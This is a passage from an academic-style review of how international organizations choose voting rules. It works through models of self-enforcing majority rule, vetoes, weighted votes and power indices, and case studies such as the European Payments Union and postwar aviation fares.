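
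Acting also places a burden on each government, and those with a light burden gain from the action while those with a heavy one lose. At the start, no government knows which side it will be on in any future decision. All have the same chances, and the side a government is on in one decision doesn't help predict its side in the next. They choose their voting rule at this stage, so they all want the rule that benefits a typical member most.

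For each decision, every government first learns its own cost, which the others cannot see. The governments then vote at the same time and in public. After the vote, each government decides whether to act. The vote reveals who favours the action but does not require anyone to take part.

If there were only one decision, majority rule would fail because an outvoted government would avoid its loss by doing nothing and face no consequences. Unanimity would still work, because a government that voted yes wants to act as long as everyone else does. Maggi and Morelli emphasize that unanimity only requires members to coordinate, whereas majority rule also requires some way to make outvoted members comply.

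Repeated voting can give an outvoted government a reason to obey, as in the earlier example of skipped safety tests. In the model, if any member disobeys a vote, all joint action ends for good. The discount factor, d, is the value a government puts on a gain at the next vote compared with the same gain now. If cooperation is worth U per vote on average, cooperation in all future votes is worth d/(1 − d) × U. An outvoted government obeys if its loss from acting is no greater than that amount.

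The main result is that when d is at or above a critical value, the best rule that members will obey is the one they would choose if an outside authority enforced every vote. That rule uses the threshold h/(g + h) from the equal-stakes calculation, rounded up to a whole number of members, which Maggi and Morelli assume falls between a bare majority and unanimity. Below the critical value, the best rule is unanimity. Unanimity can therefore be the right choice even for states that would all prefer majority voting if they could trust one another to respect the results.

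### Three states and a joint action

In a simplified version, constructed here as an illustration, three states vote on a joint action that needs all three. Each state is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from it, independently of the others.

| States in favour | Chance | Total gain if they act | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | act | act |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | act | do not act |
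| 1 | 3/8 | −1 | do not act | do not act |
| 0 | 1/8 | −3 | do not act | do not act |

Under majority rule the states act in the first two cases, and the expected total gain is 3/8 + 3/8 = 0.75, or 0.25 per vote for each state. Under unanimity they act only in the first case, and each state's expected gain is 0.125 per vote. The expected gain is therefore twice as large under majority rule, if the outvoted state obeys.

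That state could save 1 by refusing to act, but it would give up 0.25 at every later vote. It obeys only if d/(1 − d) × 0.25 is at least 1, so the discount factor d must be at least 0.8. If d is lower, majority voting would break down the first time a state lost, and the states would do better to require unanimity from the start.

Suppose d is 0.9. Future cooperation is then worth 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so an outvoted state accepts an ordinary loss of 1. But if a single vote has triple the usual stakes, an outvoted state can save 3 by disobeying, which is more than future cooperation is worth, so a rule that had worked for years would fail on the most important decision.

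The states can avoid this by requiring unanimity for high-stakes votes and a majority for the rest. Suppose one vote in ten has triple stakes and everyone can recognize these votes in advance. If the states decide everything by majority, cooperation is worth 0.30 per vote on average, or 2.7 in total when d is 0.9. That is less than the loss of 3 from a high-stakes vote, so a state that loses one will disobey. If they use both rules, cooperation is worth about 0.26 per vote, or 2.4 in total. No state then has to accept a loss of 3, and 2.4 is enough to make it accept a loss of 1. With these numbers, using both rules is best whenever d is between about 0.79 and 0.91.

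Maggi and Morelli prove the general version of this result and offer it as a reason why the EU requires unanimity for foreign policy but not for most other matters. Buchanan and Tullock also recommend stricter rules where more is at stake, but because members want protection from damaging decisions. In this example, all three states would be better off deciding high-stakes issues by majority if they could bind themselves to obey, and they use unanimity only because they cannot.

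The problem arises when one vote matters far more than the votes states expect to follow it. An organization that mostly handles technical business but occasionally decides something vital is therefore especially exposed. High stakes alone do not cause the problem, because if the stakes of every vote tripled, the value of future cooperation would triple too, and the critical value of d would still be 0.8.

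### Why a compromise threshold may not help

Negotiators who find simple majority too risky and unanimity too paralysing often choose a supermajority. In Maggi and Morelli's model, this does not make decisions easier to enforce. Requiring more votes makes a government less likely to be outvoted, but an outvoted government still gains as much by disobeying. A higher threshold also blocks some worthwhile actions, so a government that disobeys has less future cooperation to lose.

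A group of five states, unlike a group of three, can choose a rule between majority and unanimity by requiring four votes. With the same stakes of 1, a three-vote rule is worth about 0.19 per vote to each of the five states, a four-vote rule 0.125 and unanimity only 0.03. An outvoted state will obey the three-vote rule if d is at least 0.84, but the four-vote rule is harder to enforce because the state will obey it only if d is at least 0.89.

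Real organizations often require two-thirds or three-fourths majorities. The model can explain these thresholds only as the ones members would choose even if defiance were not a concern, because they mind unwanted change more than they value wanted change. It does not support the common idea that a higher threshold helps prevent outvoted states from defying decisions. This result depends on the assumption that every outvoted state faces the same loss. If losses varied, the states outvoted by a large majority might usually be only mildly opposed, and a higher threshold could then improve compliance.

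### Patience, agreement and payments

The discount factor depends on a government's patience, how often the organization votes, and how likely the government is to still be in office at the next vote. Suppose a government values a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain today. If the three states vote every year, d is 0.9 and majority rule holds. If they vote every third year, d falls to about 0.73 and majority rule fails. It also fails with annual votes if the government sees a 15 percent chance of losing office before the next vote and doesn't care what happens once it is out of office, because d is then about 0.77. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority rule in organizations that vote often and whose members have stable governments.

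They also find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to agree, because such members get more out of cooperation and so have more to lose. If half of all issues affected the three states identically, majority rule would be worth 0.375 per vote instead of 0.25, and the critical value of d would fall from 0.8 to about 0.73. But its advantage over unanimity would shrink from 0.125 per vote to about 0.06, since unanimity blocks less when members think alike. States with similar interests may therefore not think majority rule worth the trouble of amending a treaty, even though they could enforce it more easily.

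Payments to outvoted states can also help secure their compliance. With d at 0.75, future cooperation is worth 0.75 to each of the three states, which is not enough to make an outvoted state accept a loss of 1. If the two winners each pay it 0.125 after it has acted, its net loss falls to 0.75 and it is just willing to obey. The winners are willing to pay because 0.125 is much less than they would lose if cooperation ended. If the payments are larger, the winners may refuse to make them, and a state that favours the action may vote no to collect compensation. If governments care little enough about the future, no promise of payment is credible and unanimity remains the best they can do.

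In the version of the model where new members apply over time, some organizations begin with unanimity and later switch to majority rule, but none switches the other way. Members can turn applicants away, so expansion never makes the organization less valuable to them, and an outvoted member never has less to lose than before. The switch occurs only if the benefit of joint action grows enough with membership, because extra members alone make majority rule harder to enforce. For example, the critical value rises from 0.80 with three states to 0.84 with five.

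This gives the same association between size and majority voting as V1, but in V1 the cause is the danger that any one of many members will block decisions. Besides the EU, Maggi and Morelli cite the International Organization for Standardization, which switched to majority rule in the 1970s. The WTO has kept consensus despite its size. The model fits this if governments discount future trade decisions so heavily that they would not obey when outvoted, but that is hard to test because nobody can observe the discount factor directly.

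### If some states can go ahead alone

The results so far concern actions that require every member to take part. Many actions don't, and a group of willing states can then proceed without the rest, as most EU members did when they adopted the euro and Britain stayed out. Maggi and Morelli show that their main result holds for these actions in a modified form. If governments value the future enough, they use a rule with two thresholds. Above the lower one, the states that voted yes may act alone, and above the higher one, every state must join. If governments don't value the future enough, only willing states ever act, so no state has to take part against its will and none can stop the others.

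This works only if states that stay out receive little of the benefit. If they benefit anyway, as they would from cleaner air, even governments that favour the action are tempted to let others do the work. As with an escape clause, the arrangement also achieves little if the states it is meant to restrain stay out.

A threat to punish disobedience by ending all cooperation forever is not very credible, because the remaining members would rather carry on. Maggi and Morelli suggest expulsion instead, which is just as bad for the offender but harms the others much less. In the three-state example, it could leave them no worse off. Two states that must both agree act together one time in four, so each expects 0.25 per vote, as before. But this works only if two states can carry out the action by themselves. If they need the third, it knows the others will not expel it.

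### States that expect to lose

Suppose that one state in the three-state example favours each proposal with probability p, while the other two still have an even chance of favouring each one. A proposal then passes with probability 0.75 if this state votes yes and 0.25 if it votes no. Majority rule is therefore worth 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, to this state.

If p is 0.4, the state expects 0.15 per vote and will obey only if d is at least 0.87. If p is 0.25, it expects nothing and will not accept a loss however patient it is, though unanimity is still worth about 0.06 per vote to it. In a body like this, even a state that supports one proposal in four would accept only a rule that lets it block. Maggi and Morelli's argument for majority voting thus depends at least as much on members taking turns at losing as on patience. They expect that where some members have persistently less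 to lose from a breakdown, the best rule may give a veto to those members alone.

### What members know when they vote

In Maggi and Morelli's model, governments know exactly how a proposal will affect them by the time they vote. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe 2014) relaxes this assumption. It considers a group that wants a reform only if it harms no one, where each member holds some private information. Under unanimity a no vote is also a veto, so a member with mild doubts cannot express them without blocking the reform. The paper finds that majority rule with a separate right of veto works better, because it pools members' information and still protects any member the reform would harm. But if members use the veto as a bargaining threat instead of keeping it for real harm, the holdout problem that Buchanan and Tullock described returns.

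*Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models two factions that must both approve a project. They can approve it only while it is sufficiently unclear which of them it favours, because a faction that expects to lose will refuse. Delay gradually reveals which faction that is, so a body that needs the consent of all sides may be unable to agree if it waits until the facts are known.

### Rules that survive a vote to change them

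Buchanan and Tullock noticed that a group also needs a rule for choosing its voting rule, and another for choosing that one, and they stopped the regress by assuming unanimity at the first stage. Barberà and Jackson address the problem directly, calling a voting rule self-stable if no alternative would win a vote held under the existing rule. For example, a rule that requires seven votes is self-stable if no other rule has seven members who prefer it.

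In their model, each member has a known probability of favouring a proposed change, and gets 1 if the vote goes its way and 0 otherwise. Members who are more likely to favour change want lower thresholds. If all members have the same probability, simple majority is self-stable, and it is the only self-stable rule if the number of members is odd. This holds even for a very conservative group in which each member supports only one proposal in a hundred. The reason is that when most members favour a proposal, any given member is more likely than not to be among them, so it wants the majority to prevail.

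Simple majority rule can be unstable when members differ in how often they want change. Barberà and Jackson describe ten voters, six who almost always want change and four who almost never do. The six prefer a threshold of four votes, and the other four prefer eight. A simple majority rule of six votes does not last, because the six have enough votes to lower it. A rule of seven or eight votes lasts because the six cannot change it by themselves.

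Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another of their examples, three of five members favour change half the time, the fourth three-eighths of the time and the fifth three-sixteenths of the time. Four members would lower a four-vote rule to three, and three of them would then lower it to two. The other two members would then have enough votes to raise it back to three.

A separate, stricter rule for amendments solves this. If a group decides ordinary business by simple majority but requires unanimity to change that rule, the arrangement is self-stable in every group, because at least one member always objects to raising the threshold and at least one to lowering it. A strict voting rule is fragile when a simple majority can change it. California used to require a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. In 2000 they lowered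 it to 55 percent, with 53.4 percent in favour.

A two-thirds requirement for amendments is not always strict enough. In a group of sixteen where eleven members almost always favour change, those eleven would vote to lower the threshold for ordinary business below a majority, and they have just over two thirds of the votes, enough to pass the amendment.

These results assume equal votes, independent preferences and losers who obey, so they apply more easily to a legislature than to a treaty organization. They also concern which rules last, not which rules are good, as Barberà and Jackson stress. When amendment requires unanimity, a rule lasts as long as every alternative would leave at least one member worse off. Changing the WTO's consensus rule requires unanimity, so the rule's long life is not evidence that it serves most members well. If the members all expected to win and lose about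 equally often, had similar stakes and trusted each other to obey, they would all gain from majority voting and could adopt it unanimously. They have not, so at least one of those conditions probably fails, though the models alone are not enough to identify which.

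## Models of unequal votes and vetoes

At the World Bank, the United States has about 16 percent of the votes, Britain and France have less than 4 percent each, and Sweden and Denmark have less than 1 percent each, according to *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026). These states are equals in international law, and any of them could have refused to join. Most models of the best voting threshold give every member one vote, so they cannot explain why states accept unequal votes. The usual explanation starts from a state's outside option, which is what it can obtain by staying out of an institution or leaving it.

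### What it takes for each state to join

A state joins if it expects at least as much from membership under the proposed voting rule as from its outside option. In the earlier example, a joint action needed all three states, and each was equally likely to gain or lose 1. Now suppose one state is strong and the other two are weak. The table shows each state's expected payoff per vote if outvoted states obey.

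| Rule | Strong state | Each weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Any two states decide | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two states decide, but the strong state must be one of them | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| The strong state decides alone | 0.5 | 0 |

If no state can achieve anything alone, all three will join under majority rule, and the weak states have no reason to offer more. If the strong state can get 0.3 by itself, it refuses majority rule but accepts the second rule, which gives it a veto. The weak states agree because 0.125 is better than nothing. If the strong state can get 0.4 by itself, it will join only if it decides everything. The weak states gain nothing from that, so any small cost of membership keeps them out.

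The strong state can obtain a veto only because the others need its contribution. If the two weak states could carry out the action by themselves, each would expect 0.25 per vote from a body in which both had to agree, so they would rather do without the strong state than give it a veto. Conjecture V2, that control follows contributions, therefore holds best for contributions that nobody else can replace.

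A state with a good outside option may still accept less than full control. According to an informal *lit review of some international organisations*, the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but it gave up some control to get the public relations benefits of an international organization, Intelsat.

The strong state can also change the others' outside options. If it can lower each weak state's payoff from staying out by 0.05, both will join even if the strong state decides everything. Duffield objected that rational design theory leaves out this kind of imposed arrangement.

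Payments could keep the strong state in and leave the weak states better off. Under majority rule, each weak state could pay the strong state 0.025 per vote, which would bring the strong state up to 0.3 and leave each weak state with 0.225 instead of 0.125. But a promise to pay is less secure than a veto written into the treaty. Caro-Burnett (2020) points out in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* that the UN Charter does not mention payments to compensate countries that a decision harms.

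The veto that keeps the strong state in also makes the weak states more likely to defy a vote they lose. Under majority rule, an outvoted state obeys if the discount factor is at least 0.8. When the strong state has a veto, the weak states expect only half as much from cooperation, so the minimum rises to 0.89.

### Safeguards for the weak

Members can also change an organization's policies after it has formed. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model a core of states that can always outvote a weak group. Both groups benefit from the original agreement, but the core can later pass measures that shift benefits from the weak group to itself.

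Suppose the agreement is worth 4 to each side. The weak group would lose 3 by breaking away without a legal right to do so, but it would gain 1 by breaking commitments that the core still kept. Leaving is worth −2 to the weak group, so the core can take 6 from it before it leaves. The weak group foresees this and refuses to join. If it has a veto, the core can take nothing and both sides keep 4. If it has a free right to leave, it avoids the loss of 3, so leaving is worth 1 and the core can take only 3. The core then ends up with 7 and the weak group with 1.

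In the model, the weak group will join with either a veto or an exit right. It prefers the veto, the core prefers the exit right, and the side that makes the final offer gets the safeguard it prefers. This may explain why weighted voting and exit clauses often occur together. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, reports that exit clauses appear in 77 percent of organizations with weighted votes and 41 percent of those that require unanimity. It also quotes an adviser to the US State Department who described the right to leave the IMF as a brake on members with many votes.

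Contributors that receive no loans also need a reason to stay in a lending institution that one power dominates. Malis and colleagues model an organization whose staff know more than its members about how well a project would promote development. The staff care only about getting their projects approved, and they lose credibility when members reject one. The leading state cares only about a project's political value to itself, while the other members care about both development and their own private benefits.

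When the leading state has 16 percent of the votes and decisions need a simple majority, a project needs about 40 percent of the other members' votes if the leading state supports it and about 60 percent if the leading state opposes it. The staff therefore require less evidence that a project will help development before recommending it if the leading state likes it. The other members still prefer to give the leading state a fairly large share of the votes, because staff who can count on its support are more willing to make recommendations. But if its share becomes too large, the staff have little reason to care about development, and the other members may leave.

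In this model, a larger vote share is worth less to the leading state when the staff are more expert, because expert staff can win approval for good projects without its help. If they are expert enough, the leading state may leave the institution. This conclusion depends on the leading state caring mainly about politics. If it cared enough about development, it would have no conflict with the other members.

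### Votes are not power

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51. B's 49 votes are only as useful as C's single vote, because either state can pass a proposal with A, but the two together cannot pass one without A.

The Shapley-Shubik index measures this kind of influence. It is based on every order in which the members could join a coalition in favour of a proposal. A member's index is the share of those orders in which that member turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

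| Order of joining | Member that makes the coalition win |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's index is 4/6, and B's and C's are 1/6 each. The index is the Shapley value applied to votes, and the proportions are the same as in the naval patrol example.

The indices change with the threshold, even though the votes stay the same.

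| Votes needed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 52 to 99 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If a decision requires 52 votes, A and C together fall one vote short, so B has a veto and C's vote can never change the result. If it requires all 100, each member has a veto and the weights no longer matter. A high threshold therefore gives members with large weights a veto, but weights make less difference as the threshold approaches unanimity. In the international fusion project ITER, for example, the EU has 45 percent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10 percent. But many decisions require unanimity, according to Forethought, and the EU's extra votes give it no advantage on those.

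The index measures how members share influence, not how easily one of them can stop a decision. Suppose one member has 16 percent of the votes and a very large number of tiny members hold the rest. Its index is about 0.19 if decisions need 50 percent and about 0.18 if they need 85 percent. It can block a decision alone only under the higher threshold, but many combinations of small members can block one then too, so its share of the total influence hardly changes. Founders worried about deadlock would learn more by asking who can block a decision.

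Each of the UN Security Council's 15 members has one vote, but a resolution needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members. If abstentions are ignored, each permanent member has a power index of about 0.196 and each elected member about 0.002, roughly a hundredth as much. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) uses a model of bargaining in which members without a veto get none of the gains from a committee's decisions. In the example with a threshold of 51, B and C would compete to be A's partner by accepting smaller and smaller shares until A kept everything. The article considers deadlines and adding members without vetoes as ways to limit the power of those with vetoes.

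### Self-enforcing weights and the Security Council

Caro-Burnett extends Maggi and Morelli's model of self-enforcing rules to states that differ in how much they gain and lose. If states are patient enough, the best rule gives each state's vote a fixed weight. When the rule is meant to serve all members equally, that weight is proportional to how much better off the state is after a welcome action than after an unwelcome one. For example, a state that gains or loses 3 gets three times as many votes as one that gains or loses 1.

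In Caro-Burnett's model, states that are too impatient for this rule can still do better than unanimity by taking actions at partial strength. In one example with three states, the rule is meant to serve only the first. Each state favours an action nine times in ten, and the second and third gain 1.5 from an action they favour and lose 1 from one they oppose. If the discount factor is at least 0.47, these two carry out whatever the first decides. If it is 0.3, they refuse to carry out a full action they oppose, but they will carry out one at about 48 percent strength. States might therefore respond to weak enforcement by diluting decisions instead of giving every member a veto.

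To apply the model to the UN, Caro-Burnett assumes that the five permanent members designed the rules for their own benefit but needed every other state to take part. Giving each of the five a veto is then best for them as a group if one founder's loss from an unwelcome action exceeds the combined gains of the other four. In the model, the remaining states obey decisions they had no vote on because they are still better off as members than if they left.

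If those states are only moderately patient, the founders must sometimes give them influence to keep them from defecting. In the model, the founders can do this by creating a council on which those states take turns. One version has five permanent members with vetoes, ten rotating members and a threshold of nine votes, as the Security Council does. In another example, states that lose more from unwelcome actions hold rotating seats more often, which Caro-Burnett compares to the frequent election of Japan, India and Brazil.

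The model's match with the Security Council is weaker evidence than it looks. The model does not predict the Council's actual size or voting threshold, because many other combinations produce the same decisions. In the model, membership also depends on what each state wants on the issue at hand, whereas the Council's elected members serve for two years and cannot know which crises will arise. Caro-Burnett suggests that states may learn one another's preferences informally before the election, but that could apply only to issues already on the agenda. The explanation of the vetoes also depends on the founders caring only about themselves, although Caro-Burnett writes that the rotation results would still hold if they gave the other states a small weight.

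A strong state may be able to act without the Council. In 2001, the political scientist Erik Voeten analysed how this option affects bargaining among the Council's members. Caro-Burnett describes the outcome as a compromise that leaves some countries equally well off whether or not they take part.

A member's outside option, meaning its ability to act without the Council, can weaken another member's veto. Suppose the Council must choose how forcefully to intervene in a conflict, on a scale from 0 to 10. A superpower wants 10, another permanent member wants 3, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to its preferred level. If the superpower cannot act alone, the other member will veto anything above 6 because it would prefer no intervention. Now suppose the superpower can intervene alone at level 10, but finds this as bad as a compromise three points below its preferred level.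 It will then reject any compromise below 7. The other member will accept 7, or even 9, because a veto would lead to 10. Although it still has its veto, the result is more forceful than anything it would have accepted before.

### Votes that reflect what is at stake

Participation conditions predict which weights states will accept, but those weights may not produce good decisions. Barberà and Jackson's *On the Weights of Nations* calculates the most efficient voting weight for each country's representative. If 62 percent of a country's people favour a proposal and 38 percent oppose it, the country's net stake is 24 percent of its population. The efficient weight is the expected net stake, given that the representative votes yes or no. A large country whose people are usually evenly divided may therefore have a lower efficient weight than a smaller, more united one.

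States that would lose little by staying out of an organization can bargain for more votes, whereas an efficient allocation would give more votes to the states with the most at stake. These allocations can be nearly opposite, because a state that suffers badly from a problem has little to gain by refusing to join an organization that might solve it.

Fixed weights also cannot adjust to the importance of each decision. Some organizations divide their members into chambers that vote separately, one of the devices Posner and Sykes list. Suppose a decision needs a majority of a commodity's 4 producers and a majority of its 36 consumers. Two producers can then block it, but one cannot. Separate chambers protect a minority that the founders can identify, but not one that forms later around a new issue.

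Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting could in theory solve the problem. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) proposes it for democracies, where equal votes give no extra weight to people who care more. Members buy votes on each decision at a price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, a member that cares three times as much as another buys roughly three times as many votes, rather than every vote it can. In the earlier case where two states would each gain 1 and a third would lose 3, majority rule passes the harmful proposal. If each state bought votes in proportion to its stake, the proposal would lose by three votes to two.

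Quadratic voting would be difficult to use in international organizations. Rich states would find votes cheap relative to their income. Blocs would have a large advantage over single states: the EU's 27 members could buy one vote each for a total of 27, while a state acting alone would pay 729 for 27 votes. The losers would also still need a reason to obey. Posner and Sykes think quadratic voting may be too new to be adopted soon, and value it partly for what it shows about existing rules.

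### Formal equality and informal control

A rival view holds that strong states do not need extra votes because they can get their way informally. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that organizations have two parallel sets of rules. Malis and colleagues describe these as formal rules based on consensus and informal rules that give powerful countries exceptional access.

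Weak states may prefer letting the strong state take over high-stakes votes to giving it a formal veto. Suppose, in the three-state example, that one vote in ten has triple the usual stakes. If the strong state has a veto on everything, it expects 0.45 per vote and each weak state expects 0.15. If it takes over only the high-stakes votes and accepts majority rule on the rest, it expects 0.375 and each weak state expects 0.225. A strong state with an outside option of 0.35 would accept either arrangement, and the weak states would do better under the second. But this works only if the strong state restrains itself on ordinary votes, which no formal rule requires.

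Steinberg makes a similar argument about trade in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002). GATT and WTO members followed the formal rules when they launched trade rounds, but the United States and the European Community used their power outside those rules in the bargaining that closed them. Steinberg calls the consensus rule organized hypocrisy because it lets members uphold sovereign equality while the results reflect unequal power. Powerful states keep the rule partly because they learn from the talks what other states want, which helps them set the agenda. A poor country can legally object to a proposal, but it may not be able to withstand the political and economic consequences of holding out.

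World Bank and IMF boards rarely vote, but this does not show that informal power determines their decisions. The chair judges consensus partly by adding up the votes of the directors on each side. At the IMF, the "sense of the meeting" is a position whose supporters could win a formal vote. Malis and colleagues conclude that voting weights influence decisions even when nobody votes.

Cases where votes and informal power would produce different results are more informative. Between 1992 and 1996, US representatives at the development banks voted against loans on environmental grounds more than 100 times, and the boards almost always approved the loans anyway. This suggests that formal limits matter even to the strongest member. However, staff may never propose the loans the United States would oppose most strongly, so a fair test would also need records of projects dropped before they reached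 the board. The choice of World Bank president, by contrast, suggests that informal power can matter more than votes. The United States has far less than half the votes, but every president from 1946 until the post became vacant in 2005 had been American, and few doubted the next would be too, according to *Representation and Power in International Organization* (2017).

Druschke and Nievas (2026) compare organizations in *The Global Democratic Deficit* and find that about 70 percent of World Bank and IMF funds go to countries aligned with the G7. At the UN, where votes depend much less on contributions, only about 20 percent of funds go to countries aligned with the Security Council's permanent members. If informal power were enough to produce this tilt, one would expect a stronger tilt at the UN too. But the organizations do different work, and Druschke and Nievas caution that their results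 do not prove causation. A better test would follow one organization over time. The formal explanation would be favoured if decisions changed soon after voting shares did while members' wealth and military power stayed the same, and the informal one if decisions followed wealth and power while the shares stayed fixed.

Both explanations may be right for different decisions. *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* (Schneider, 2011) finds that the results of routine EU bargaining depend more on members' political and economic leverage than on formal rules, which puts weak states at a disadvantage. But a state that expects to lose from EU enlargement can obtain better terms by threatening to block it. A formal veto seems to help a weak state most when the other states badly want a decision and cannot bypass the veto.

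## Case studies of how voting rules were negotiated

The models show which voting rules would suit states with given interests. Negotiators also have to work with older organizations, ask for money and satisfy legislatures at home. Case studies can show what they feared and which concessions they traded.

### The 2001 scorecard

The special issue that introduced rational design theory contained eight case studies, on subjects from the enlargement of NATO to the treatment of prisoners of war. In the concluding article, Koremenos and colleagues scored each case against the conjectures it addressed. Nearly 70 percent of the findings strongly supported the theory, but the four findings on control all came from two cases.

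| Conjecture | European Payments Union | Postwar aviation |
|---|---|---|
| V1: more members, less individual control | not scored | not supported |
| V2: unequal contributions, unequal control | supported with qualification | not scored |
| V3: more uncertainty, more power to block | supported | supported |

Koremenos and colleagues are right not to claim much from so few findings. If a coin toss had decided each of the four findings, at least three would have favoured the theory 31 percent of the time.

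The findings are sparse because of how the project matched conjectures to cases. The editors asked contributors to address the conjectures most relevant to their own research, with particular attention to negative results, instead of drawing a sample of institutions and testing every conjecture on each one. A blank in the scorecard therefore means a conjecture was irrelevant to the case or outside the contributor's focus. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge in a note that this could bias the results. For example, if states faced great uncertainty but adopted no vetoes, the case might appear as a blank when it should count against V3. However, the editors wrote the conjectures before the case studies began, so they did not fit them to the results.

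### The European Payments Union

After the Second World War, Western European countries traded under about two hundred bilateral agreements, each meant to balance trade between two countries. Governments wanted to avoid paying one another in hard currency (gold or dollars) because they needed it to buy American goods. Oatley (2001), in *Multilateralizing Trade and Payments in Postwar Europe*, reports that reserves covered about three months of imports in 1951, down from almost fourteen months before the war.

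Pooling the debts would have helped. If Britain owed Italy and Italy owed Belgium the same amount, Britain could pay Belgium directly and Italy would need no hard currency. But governments could not predict how much they would gain or lose from pooling, so their first agreement gave them vetoes. A transfer that increased any bilateral debt needed the consent of every government involved. Only five governments became full members, and eight others reserved the right to block even transfers that increased no debt. The economist Robert Triffin estimated that between 1947 and June 1950 such arrangements cleared only about 4 percent of what a fully automatic system would have cleared.

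The United States could supply the missing dollars through the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for Europe. American officials hesitated because they feared that European governments would use the money to import more and put off becoming competitive. They wanted a managing board that could press governments to change their economic policies and would decide by majority, so that no government could protect itself by blocking a decision.

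The European governments disagreed about whether debtors or creditors should adjust their economies. Creditors, led by Belgium, wanted debts settled mostly in hard currency, which would force debtors to cut spending. Debtors, led by Britain, wanted generous credit, which would push creditors to expand their economies. Under majority voting, the board could have imposed either policy. Neither side knew which would control the majority, so both preferred unanimity.

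The compromise of 1950 gave the United States majority rule on the board. But committees of the Organization for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), the body that coordinated Marshall aid, also had to adopt the board's decisions, and those committees decided by unanimity. The board also had no right to initiate proposals about economic and financial policies.

American money eased the remaining conflict by covering the difference between what debtors paid in hard currency and what creditors received. Each country had a quota divided into five equal parts, and the share of a debt payable in hard currency rose from nothing in the first part to 80 percent in the fifth. Creditors received half of everything above the first part in hard currency. With a quota of 100, a country that owed 60 paid 12 in hard currency, while a country that was owed 60 received 20. Officials calculated that under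 these rules creditors would have received $535.5 million between October 1948 and March 1950 instead of $152 million, while debtors would have paid $106 million instead of $152 million.

The negotiations support V3 specifically, because both creditors and debtors wanted a veto. If everyone had known that creditors would control the board, debtors would still have wanted a veto, but creditors would have had good reason to prefer majority rule. The conflict over who should adjust can therefore explain why one side wanted a veto, but explaining why both did requires uncertainty about which side would hold the majority.

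A rival explanation is that the governments inherited their veto because the payments union was part of the OEEC, which already used unanimity. This probably made the veto easier to obtain, but it does not explain why European governments insisted on sending the board's decisions to OEEC committees when the United States wanted an independent board.

The evidence for V2 is weaker than the scorecard suggests. The United States provided the capital but had no vote because it was not a member of the OEEC. Oatley calls this inconsistent with V2 and attributes it to the peculiarities of the OEEC. Koremenos and colleagues still count the case as a qualified success, since the United States established majority rule on the board and had further influence through conditional aid. But that influence was largely informal, and the project covered only explicit arrangements, so by the project's own standard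 the case counts against V2.

The case also shows that large contributors do not always ask for extra votes. The United States mainly feared that governments receiving its money would block any attempt to discipline them, so it tried to remove their vetoes.

### Fares and routes in postwar aviation

In 1944 governments met in Chicago but failed to agree on how to divide international air traffic. Two years later, in Bermuda, the United States and Britain signed a bilateral agreement that became a model for others. American airlines then carried about 60 percent of the world's passengers, and Britain feared they would dominate the market. As a concession, the United States agreed to let the airlines' association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), set fares.

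Pairs of governments decided which airlines could fly between their countries and how many seats they could offer. Airlines set fares together at conferences, where they had to agree unanimously on fares for major routes. Richards (2001), in *Institutions for Flying*, describes the result as a cartel that lasted more than thirty years. According to IATA, governments insisted on overseeing fares but could not in practice work them out themselves, so they kept a right of final approval. Because most airlines were state-owned, many governments had two chances to block a fare, first through their airline at the conference and then by refusing approval.

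V1 predicts that so many states would have given up their individual vetoes. Koremenos and colleagues argue that this prediction failed because aviation had symbolic and military importance. States had claimed sovereignty over their airspace since 1919, when they were thinking of its military uses. National airlines were also a matter of prestige. Benson argues that great powers built international airlines for political rather than economic reasons.

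However, the case tests V1 less directly than the number of states suggests, because two governments could settle a route without asking anyone else. In the earlier example where each proposal was worth +10 or −8, a state with a veto expected only about 0.2 per proposal in a body of 30, but it would expect 4.5 in a body of two. By dividing the market into pairs, states could keep their vetoes without losing much.

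States could not divide fares in the same way, because a cheap fare between two countries would have drawn passengers away from neighbouring routes. Fares are therefore the real test of V1, and states kept unanimity there too. Unanimity probably worked because the airlines had similar interests. Most passengers were travelling for business or government and had few alternatives, so high fares benefited nearly every airline. The system eventually suffered more from evasion than from deadlock. From the late 1960s several Asian airlines stayed out of IATA. Members were still tempted to undercut the fares they had all agreed to, and by the early 1970s IATA's inspectors and fines could not stop widespread cheating.

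The scorecard counts aviation as support for V3 because states were uncertain how the market would develop and protected themselves with vetoes. Another of the project's conjectures predicted that they would respond to this uncertainty by building a stronger central organization. They did not, and Koremenos and colleagues treat the vetoes as a substitute for one.

Richards (1999), in *Toward a Positive Theory of International Institutions*, explained the same institutions differently, arguing that national politicians use international institutions to increase the wealth they can redistribute at home. On that account, governments wanted vetoes to protect the income of their airlines. The voting rules alone cannot show whether security or income mattered more. A government worried about security would probably care most about who flies into its territory, and one worried about income would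 probably care most about fares, but governments kept control over both.

### Changing the Antarctic Treaty

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven had claims to parts of the continent, some of which overlapped, and several others recognized no claims. The treaty left the claims unresolved and reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes. Koremenos and colleagues describe a switch from unanimity to majority rule after thirty years, which would fit V3.

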